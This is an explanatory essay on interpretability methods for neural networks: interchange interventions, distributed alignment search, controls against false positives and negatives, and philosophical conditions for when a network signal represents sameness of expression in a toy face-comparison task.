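The experimenter can split the direction into a part that the next layer uses and a part that it ignores, and swap each part separately. If neither swap works on its own but swapping both parts together does, the result probably depends on a silent pathway. In a trained network, few directions have exactly no effect, so the split will be approximate.

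The experimenter should also compare whole patterns of activity, because a combination of values can be new even when each unit stays within its own range. This happens when a partial swap sets both h₃ and h₄ to 1.

### When the map does the computing

A more flexible map than a rotation can produce a false positive even with ordinary activity. The second circuit described earlier never computes whether the expressions match. Its variable D1 records whether the shapes match, and D2 holds the final answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard show that this circuit can be turned into the high-level model by a one-to-one map that keeps D1 and replaces D2 with a new coordinate, E, which is 1 if D1 = D2 and 0 otherwise.

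To swap E, the experimenter copies it from the source, keeps the base's D1, and works backwards to D2, which is 1 if D1 = E. Suppose the base shows matching shapes and two smiles, and the source shows different shapes and two smiles. Then E is 1 in the source and D1 is 1 in the base, so D2 becomes 1 and the answer is yes. This swap should expose a site that holds the final answer, but the site now passes it and all the other swaps because the map itself has computed whether the expressions are the same.

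A rotation can't do this. If the network answers yes whenever D2 is above 0.5, swapping along the best single direction succeeds 62.5 per cent of the time, and swapping both variables succeeds 50 per cent of the time. So a search can score somewhat above chance even on a network without the variable.

Sutter and colleagues prove a much more general result. If the map can be any one-to-one function, then any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it, under the following assumptions:

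- The inputs can be listed one by one, as digital pictures can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units and layers to give each variable its own unit, in the right order, with a spare unit in each layer.

The second assumption excludes the hand-built network, because that network's first hidden layer has the same activity for two smiles as for two frowns. The assumption is realistic for many other networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, it almost surely holds for transformers with random weights.

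The proof constructs a suitable map. For one hidden layer and the variable B2, it works roughly as follows.

1. Give every pattern of activity that an ordinary input produces a set of new coordinates, chosen so that any one coordinate is enough to identify the input.
2. Let one coordinate stand for B2. Since it identifies the input, it also determines whether the expressions match.
3. Copy that coordinate from the source into the base. The result identifies both inputs, and no ordinary input produces it unless the base and source are the same.
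4. Look up the high-level model's answer for that base and source.
5. Translate the combined coordinates back into a pattern of activity that no ordinary input produces and that makes the later layers give this answer.

The face task has sixteen inputs, which form 256 base-source pairs. The base and source differ in 240 of these pairs, so the map needs 240 entries for them. Because the map stores the answer for each pair, perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is no evidence of how the network solves the task.

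### Can such maps be learned?

Gradient descent may fail to find a map even when one exists. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that Sutter and colleagues found the required interventions strikingly difficult to identify, and that even multi-layered reversible neural networks, which are flexible maps that can always be undone, could not learn them.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments mostly show false positives. Their reversible networks scored highly even on an untrained equality network. The reversible networks failed only to find the first item, and Sutter and colleagues attribute this failure to a map that was too small.

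They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one person gives something to another. The model has to name the recipient. The high-level model had one variable, for the order of the two names. The flexible maps achieved perfect IIA even in Pythia models with random weights. The maps also aligned the variable with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task, though less accurately.

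In the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy on the task began to rise only after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, including before the first step. A linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did, so they too may do some of the task themselves. Experimenters should therefore report the model's task accuracy next to IIA.

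Geiger, Harding and Icard's description better fits one other result. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its interchange intervention accuracy was low. Their flexible maps had worked on new examples in the other tests, so testing on new pairs of familiar faces would not be strict enough.

Allowing only rotations rules out the construction in the proof, but it assumes that the network stores its variables along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be. An experimenter can at least choose the maps in advance, run each on trained and untrained networks, and report all the scores. The strongest evidence for a signal would be a rotation that works on new people in the trained network but fails in the untrained one.

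### Agreement on a limited range of inputs

A simple map can also fit the wrong variable if the pictures are too limited. Suppose the two expressions match exactly when the lighting matches, and the network compares only the lighting. The site that holds the result will pass every swap for B2, because each inserted value comes from a picture in which the two properties agree.

The explanation fails to generalise, and it is wrong about the cause even for these pictures, since the network would give the same answers without any information about expressions. Restricting the explanation to pictures where lighting and expression agree would make its predictions correct, but it would still be wrong about the cause.

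The test is to show the network pictures that break the link between sameness and other shared features, such as two smiles in different lighting. These pictures are used both without intervention and as sources for swaps. No finite set of pictures can break every such link, because two networks may agree on all the tested inputs and disagree on the next one.

### When a real signal gets a low score

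A search can fail because it is in the wrong layer, as the equality networks showed. After a low score for B2, an experimenter can test the same layer for the first expression and the final answer. The layer may be too early if swaps of a single expression work, and it is probably too late if only the final answer can be swapped.

**Several copies.** Suppose a network stores B2 in three places and a later layer uses the majority value. Swapping a single copy never changes the answer because the other two still agree, so each copy looks unused when tested alone. Every test succeeds if any two copies are swapped together.

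*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in mice. While a mouse prepares a movement, activity in both halves of its motor cortex predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both, it didn't recover before the waiting period ended. A network with 12 candidate sites has 66 pairs and 220 triples to test, so it makes sense to start with sites where a probe can read sameness.

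A non-linear code can cause a false negative. Suppose a single unit holds B1 + 2B2, which is a different number for each of the four kinds of input. A later layer can recover both relations from that number, but a rotation can't separate them because they share one unit. Swapping the unit copies both relations and gives the source's answer, so the swap scores 50 per cent for B2 even though the unit encodes it.

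Non-linear codes do occur in small trained networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols, storing each symbol in the direction of the activity and its position in the size of the activity. These researchers know of no pretrained large language model with a non-linear code for a causal variable.

If a rotation fails, the experimenter can try small non-linear maps, starting with the simplest, and run the same checks on an untrained network and on new people.

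**Compensation.** Another part of the network may take over when the experimenter deletes a signal. Suppose s is 1 for matching expressions and −1 for different ones. A later part of the network makes its own comparison, t, with the same coding, and the network uses

s + (1 − |s|)t.

Normally |s| is 1, so the second term is 0 and the backup has no effect. If the experimenter deletes s by setting it to 0, the sum becomes t and the answer stays the same, which wrongly suggests that the network doesn't use s. A swap replaces s with another 1 or −1, so the backup stays at 0 and the answer changes as predicted.

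Hu and colleagues cite work by Rushing and Nanda, who found that after deleting an attention head in trained language models, later parts made up for some of the loss, by an amount that varied across inputs. To detect this, the experimenter can delete the signal again while holding the later parts at the values they had in the ordinary run. In the example, the backup term stays at 0, so the sum is 0 and the network has lost the information.

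Deletion can also exaggerate a part's importance. In zebra finches, silencing one brain region disrupts song immediately, but permanently damaging it disrupts song only temporarily. Hu and colleagues explain that suddenly silencing the region also disturbs the circuits downstream. This is another reason to prefer swapping in ordinary activity.

### Networks with a known answer

None of these controls measures how often the whole procedure gets the answer right. To do that, the experimenter needs some networks known to have the variable and others known to lack it.

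Writing the weights by hand is the safest way to get test cases for both false positives and false negatives. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built six transformers to judge whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list, each in a different way, and two counted. They then made 100 variants of each transformer, with different weights and architectures but the same procedure, all at least 96 per cent accurate.

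When tested on these networks, a method for detecting whether two networks follow the same procedure gave high scores to variants of one procedure. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting networks and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the method also detected a broader similarity among the sorting networks.

For the face task, variants of the hand-built network would have B2, and variants of the second circuit would lack it. If a search gives no false positives in 20 independent networks without B2, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 100 networks, that upper limit falls to 3 per cent.

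### Training a network to have the variable

Hand-built networks are much tidier than trained ones. Interchange intervention training, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced, produces a trained network with a variable at a chosen site. DAS leaves the network alone and adjusts the rotation, whereas this method fixes the site and adjusts the network. To build in B2, the experimenter would:

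1. Choose the units that should hold B2.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and copy those units' activity from the source into the base.
3. Make the same swap in the high-level model and record its answer.
4. Adjust the network's weights to make that answer more likely. The earlier layers receive corrections from both runs.
5. Repeat with other pairs, and include ordinary training so that the network also answers correctly without swaps.

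The 2022 paper illustrates this with a network that answers yes when both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units start as

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂  and  h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and it answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It gets all four inputs right. In the high-level model, one variable copies x₁ and the other copies x₂, and h₁ and h₂ should play these roles. Of the 32 possible swaps, 26 succeed, giving an IIA of 81.25 per cent.

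In one failure, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Copying h₁ from the source into the base gives activations of 0.45 and 0.5, a combination that no input produces. Their sum is 0.95, so the network outputs no, but the high-level model now has two 1s and outputs yes. One training step on this swap raises the weight of x₁ in h₁ to about 0.50 and the weight of x₂ in h₂ to about 0.55. It also adjusts the output weights and the cut-off, after which all 32 swaps succeed.

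If the loss reaches zero for every base and source, the high-level model describes the network exactly for the chosen variable. The example shows that all the swaps can succeed even if the loss is above zero. The method also works with images. One experiment used grids of four handwritten digits, where the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer.

A network trained in this way can serve as a positive control for DAS. The experimenter can add a random rotation after the layer and undo it before the next one, so that DAS can't succeed just by finding the units the experimenter chose. The network's answers stay the same, but B2 no longer lines up with single units. If DAS misses B2 in this network, a low score on the network of interest is only weak evidence that B2 is absent there.

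The training rewards successful swaps, so the chosen units may store two expressions for later layers to compare. Swapping parts of the site, as described earlier, would reveal this. The training also constrains only the chosen site. A network trained to match the second circuit might still compute B2 elsewhere, so hand-built networks are better negative controls.

### A checklist

The experimenter should decide what counts as a pass before running any of these checks, and use the same search settings throughout.

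| Check | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Repeat the search on a copy with random weights | The score is close to the trained network's |
| Shuffled labels | Replace B2 with a random label for each pair of people | The score on the training swaps is high |
| Held-out people | Score the final site on people who played no part in the search | The score falls sharply |
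| Held-out expressions | Learn the site with some expressions and score it on others that the network can tell apart | The site works only for the familiar expressions |
| Restricted maps | Compare whole units, rotations and non-linear maps | Only a map that also works on untrained networks succeeds |
| Normal range | Compare activity after the swap with ordinary activity, and swap the part that the next layer uses by itself | The effect depends on values that no input produces |
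| Network known to have B2 | Hide the site behind a random rotation and search for it | The search misses it |
| Network known to lack B2 | Search variants of the second circuit | The search reports a sameness signal |

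## Decide whether the signal represents sameness

A site passes the earlier checks if swaps there work on new people and the same search fails in an untrained copy of the network. To represent sameness of expression, the site must also meet Harding's three conditions: information, use and misrepresentation.

### Information and use

A linear probe that passes the controls described earlier shows that the site carries information about whether the expressions match. Harding adds that success on unseen examples shows that a later part of the network could use this correlation. But that part may not use it. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across several sciences, likewise argues that information in one brain area, even in a convenient format, may not deserve to be called a representation if it never reaches any other area.

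Swaps provide evidence that the network uses the signal as a representation, as long as the answer changes in the right way. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of a map of Toronto, which its owner could use to navigate or to soak up spilled milk. Only navigating uses what the map shows about the streets. Similarly, hidden activity can affect an answer for reasons unrelated to expressions.

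Harding discusses a language model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" at a probability of 99 per cent and "are" at 1 per cent. If removing information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has disturbed something else. For the faces, the right change is the one the high-level model predicts for each combination of shapes.

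The intervention should also leave other information intact. Harding suggests training probes for other properties and checking that their outputs hardly change. For the faces, these properties might include who is in the picture, how bright it is and whether the shapes match. Nobody can test every property, so it makes sense to choose those that could plausibly explain the answer. The probes' outputs will inevitably change a little, and a random intervention of the same size gives a baseline for how much change to tolerate.

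### Find inputs on which the signal is wrong

The network's own mistakes are better evidence of misrepresentation than swaps are, because in a mistake the network itself has put the site into the wrong state. Harding's test is to correct the site on an input the network gets wrong and see whether the answer improves.

Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to BERT treating "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher would change the hidden activity to indicate a noun, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence.

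For the faces, the test could go as follows.

1. Collect face pairs that the network gets wrong without any intervention.
2. Read the site with a probe trained on other people, and keep the pairs for which the reading is wrong.
3. Show each pair once with matching shapes and once with different shapes.
4. Replace the site's activity with activity from a pair that really has the right relation, and check whether the answer becomes correct.

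The third step checks the high-level model most closely. If the expressions differ but the site is in its "same" state, the high-level model predicts that the network will answer yes when the shapes match and no when they differ. Both answers are wrong. If the network gets only one of them wrong, the error may come from elsewhere in the network.

The pairs discarded in the second step are useful for comparison. The site was already right about them, so correcting it should not help.

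A site can misrepresent sameness only if its activity is usually informative about sameness but is wrong about a particular input. According to Harding, a site whose activity has no relation to sameness fails the condition of information, so it doesn't misrepresent anything.

### An error in the hand-built network

The hand-built network also accepts numbers between 0 and 1, so 1 can stand for a full smile and 0.996 for a very slightly weaker one. Suppose the two shapes differ by 1. Both pairs then differ, so the right answer is yes. As before, let p be the difference between the shapes and q the difference between the expressions. Here p = 1 and q = 0.004, so

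Y = |1 − 0.004| − 0.99(1 + 0.004) = 0.996 − 0.99396 ≈ 0.002.

Y is positive, so the network outputs "no". It would give the same output if the expressions were identical, so the later layers are treating the faces as matching.

To find out when this happens, take p as the larger difference. Y is positive if

p − q > 0.99(p + q),

which simplifies to 0.01p > 1.99q, or p > 199q. The same holds with p and q exchanged, so the network answers no whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other. In the example the ratio is 250. With expressions of 1 and 0.99 it would be 100, and the network would correctly answer yes. Changing the weight from 0.99 to 0.999 would raise the limit to 1,999. A weight of exactly 1 would make Y zero for every input, and the network would always answer yes.

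The small difference between the faces is still present in h₃ and h₄, and the network loses it later, when it compares that difference with a much larger one. If we keep the same faces and make the shapes match, then p = 0 and Y = 0.004 − 0.00396 = 0.00004, which is still positive, so the network correctly outputs "no". If B2 had wrongly taken the value for "same", the high-level model would predict a different answer. The activity at h₃ and h₄ is identical whether or not the shapes match.

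Correcting the site would not have revealed this. Replacing h₃ with 1 makes p and q equal, so the answer to the first input changes from no to yes. An experimenter who stopped there would have attributed the error to the face units.

A small change to the network does put the error in the face units. Let them ignore differences of up to 0.1:

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄ − 0.1)  and  h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃ − 0.1).

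The network still gets all sixteen original inputs right. But for expressions of 1 and 0.996, both units are now 0, as they are for a perfect match.

| Shapes | Right answer | Prediction if B2 is wrongly "same" | Original network | Network that ignores small differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| differ by 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| match | no | yes | no | yes |

Only the altered network makes both of the errors that the high-level model predicts.

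### An error, or a correct report of "nearly the same"?

One could also describe the altered network without mentioning any error. Let B2* be 1 when the expressions differ by no more than 0.1. A high-level model with B2* in place of B2 predicts every answer in the table, and under that model the face units should be in the same state for 1 and 0.996.

Geiger, Harding and Icard show that this problem is general. Whenever a network departs from the high-level model on some input, we can define a new variable that departs from the model in the same way. A model that uses the new variable fits the network perfectly, so the misrepresentation disappears. A claim of misrepresentation therefore depends on preferring a slightly inaccurate model to a more accurate one.

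They suggest two reasons to prefer the less accurate model. It may be simpler, and simpler models may predict more. The network may also belong to a larger system that treats its wrong answers as errors and tends to correct them, so that the simpler model describes the behaviour those corrections push the network towards.

For the original hand-built network, simplicity clearly favors saying that the signal represents sameness. An exact description would need a variable for whether the expressions differ by less than 1/199 of the difference between the shapes, which is no longer a property of the faces. Simplicity hardly helps with the altered network, because "differ by no more than 0.1" is nearly as simple as "are equal".

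In that case, whether the network has made an error depends on the task. *Use and usability* considers a hypothetical case in which objects resembling faces produce the same activity in a face-selective area of the brain as real faces do. Calling this a misrepresentation assumes that telling real faces from look-alikes matters to the organism. Similarly, the altered network has made no mistake if the right answers in the face task come from people who call both expressions smiles, but it has if the task treats any difference in strength as a difference. The experimenter should define "same" before examining the site, because anyone free to redefine it after each apparent error can explain every error away.

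Some errors remain disputed even with the labels fixed. Suppose a shadow makes a smile look like a frown, but every part of the network works as usual. Harding notes that philosophers disagree about whether such cases are misrepresentations, since some attribute the error to the environment rather than the system.

Other accounts omit the misrepresentation condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers when a language model's activity counts as a belief. Its requirements are close to information and use, but it calls misrepresentation redundant for its purposes.

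### A circuit with no step for the faces

The second circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard, which they call M\*, is a harder case. Its D2 computes the whole answer in one step, but under the map described earlier, the circuit has a variable B2 that is 1 when D1 = D2.

Trying to intervene shows why this redescription is odd. In the hand-built network, forcing B2 to 0 means writing a 1 into h₃ and a 0 into h₄. In M\*, no fixed value of D2 can reproduce this intervention, because the answer afterward should be the opposite of D1. The experimenter has to replace D2's rule with a new one, "output 1 if D1 is 0", which gives D2 a connection to D1 that the circuit doesn't have.

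Forcing B1 is also complicated. To set it to 1, the experimenter fixes D1 at 1 and makes D2 compute only whether the expressions match. To set it to 0, the experimenter fixes D1 at 0 and makes D2 compute whether they differ. (A text version of the paper gives the first recipe for setting B1 to 0, which seems to be a slip.)

Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that whatever represents sameness in M\* would have to be something more abstract than a set of activation values, identifiable only through these operations. If the two shapes match, the operation for "same shapes" leaves the circuit's behaviour unchanged, and the operation for "different shapes" changes it. In that sense the circuit already represents that the shapes are the same. Many people will think representation requires more than this, and what else they require depends on what they think representation is for.

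### How much should "represents" require?

On the most permissive view, a signal represents sameness if it plays the right causal role. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt a similarly minimal account of what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. On their account, a network implements the high-level model if someone can redescribe and group the network's variables so that every intervention on the model has a counterpart in the network with the same effect. M\* meets this condition, and anyone who knows the redescription can control the circuit perfectly and change B2 without changing B1.

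The obvious objection is that allowing any redescription makes far too many claims of implementation true. The proof by Sutter and colleagues implies that almost every network that solves the task would then implement every algorithm that solves it. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this, but reply that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much. They add that for one fixed behaviour of one system at one time, it is hard to say what more a causal explanation could provide.

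Another view is that the parts that carry the content, which philosophers call vehicles, must be natural to the system. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, argued that researchers should say what kind of thing in a network bears content. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, Shea proposed that the vehicles could be sets of points in the activity space of a group of units. The "same" state of h₃ and h₄ is such a set, containing only the point (0, 0). M\* has no such set that an experimenter could use to control the answer for sameness of expression.

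Researchers often enforce naturalness by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, because the next layer computes weighted sums and can easily use information that lies along a direction. But neuroscientists disagree about whether linear maps are too permissive or too restrictive. And if an unnatural vehicle gives the same control over the network's answers, preferring natural ones needs some justification other than control.

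Generalisation may give us reason to say that the signal represents sameness. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite Shea's paper, among others, for the view that we are justified in speaking of representations only when they play a central part in how a system handles new cases. If the network puts h₃ and h₄ into the right state by comparing whatever expressions it receives, knowing about h₃ and h₄ helps us predict what it will do with a new pair. A map that someone has constructed for a fixed list of inputs doesn't help with pairs outside that list.

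One might object that h₃ and h₄ seem to represent sameness in the hand-built network as well as anything could, even though the network never learned anything and has nothing to generalise to if its only inputs are the original sixteen. This objection matters for theories that tie content to a system's history. Harding describes one such theory, a later one of Shea's, which requires the behaviour being explained to have become established through selection or learning. Harding avoids the issue by stipulating the task, so the conditions can apply to a network whatever its history.

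The objection is weaker for trained networks, because people seldom want to explain only the answers they have already seen. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that researchers observe a small sample of behaviour, want to know what further training will do, and usually have only a partial idea of what the task includes. They keep the minimal account of implementation but hold that a good explanation has to do more. Their position seems the most useful one for an experimenter, because it makes part of a philosophical dispute testable.

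### Replace the faces with arrows

Suppose a child succeeds with shapes and faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child follows the high-level model, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. B2 would then record whether the arrows point the same way. If the child fails, Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that B2 represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

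The test is trivial for the hand-built network because it receives only numbers. Whoever writes 1 for "up" and 0 for "down" has already converted the arrows into numbers that fit the task. A network that receives pictures has to make that conversion itself.

The experimenter should first check that the network can tell single arrows apart, then measure its answers to pictures with two shapes and two arrows. If those answers are right, the experimenter should copy activity from arrow pictures into face pictures, using the site and rotation already found with faces. A new search on arrows could find a different signal, so it would not show whether the signal found with faces represents sameness.

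The base has matching shapes and two smiles, so its answer is yes. The first source has different shapes, with one arrow pointing up and one pointing down, and its answer is also yes. If the site carries the same signal for arrows as for faces, copying that signal from the source into the base should change the base's answer to no. A second source has different shapes and two upward arrows, so its answer is no, but copying its signal should leave the base's answer at yes. If the site held the final answer instead, each copy would give the base the source's answer, and the site would fail both tests.

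| Answers to arrow pictures | Swaps from arrows into faces | What the site represents |
|---|---|---|
| right | succeed | sameness of expression and of direction |
| right | fail | sameness of expression; the network handles arrows in another way |
| wrong, although it can tell single arrows apart | not needed | sameness of expression |
| wrong, and it can't tell single arrows apart | not needed | no conclusion about arrows |

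In the second row, the network may compare arrows at a different site, or at the same site with a different code. Swaps between two arrow pictures would help tell these apart, because the swaps should succeed at the same site if only the code differs.

If the test also succeeded with arrows, the experimenter could extend the claim from faces only to arrows. If the network had been trained on the task with arrows, the site might still carry one signal for both faces and arrows, but the experimenter could not say that the network had extended a signal for faces to something new.

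### Predicting answers to new inputs

If located variables are a good guide to how a network handles new cases, they should help to predict when it will fail. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five tasks, mainly with the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to locate variables on ordinary inputs. They then changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the answer and tried to predict which answers the model would get right.

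Their most successful method uses swaps, with the new input as the source. It copies the located activity into several bases that the network has already answered correctly. If the network's answers after the swaps match the high-level model's predictions, the method predicts that the network's answer to the new input is right. If they don't match, the located variable has probably not taken a proper value, and the method predicts an error.

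In one task, the model judges whether an item's price lies between two limits. Changing the currency format, for example from dollars to lira, reduced its accuracy from 96 to 91 per cent. The table shows how well several methods separated right answers from wrong ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer ranked above every wrong one.

| Basis of the prediction | Ordinary prices | Changed currency |
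|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its first words | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe on the located variables | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Swaps of the located variables | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probes were best on familiar inputs but lost most of their advantage when the currency changed, while the swaps lost much less. In another task, the model had to work out which of two named people was meant. When the names came from another language, the swaps scored 0.997 and the model's confidence scored 0.767.

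The swap method was best in eight of ten kinds of change, and it improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. The 0.856 in the table comes from reading the answer from the model's text, but a cruder version that used only the probabilities of the first words scored 0.624, no better than confidence.

Sites with higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally gave better predictions, but this stopped being true as IIA approached 1. Some sites in early layers had high IIA and still predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes those variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. They propose using predictive success to choose between sites with similar IIA.

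These results support the link between causal role and generalisation, but only for a modest change in inputs. The test inputs in lira were still prices, so the test is closer to showing the network new people than to replacing faces with arrows. The method also needs a good high-level model. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where researchers know only part of the mechanism, the swaps scored 0.785, below confidence at 0.810.

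Using the method on faces would require care in choosing the source of B2's expected value, which Huang and colleagues allow to be either the new input or the model's own answer. Suppose two expressions differ but the site is fully in its "same" state. Every base will then respond as if the faces matched. If the expected value comes from the network's own wrong answer, the responses will match it, and the method will predict that the answer is right. If the expected value comes from human labels for the two expressions, the responses will not match it, and the method will detect the misrepresentation.
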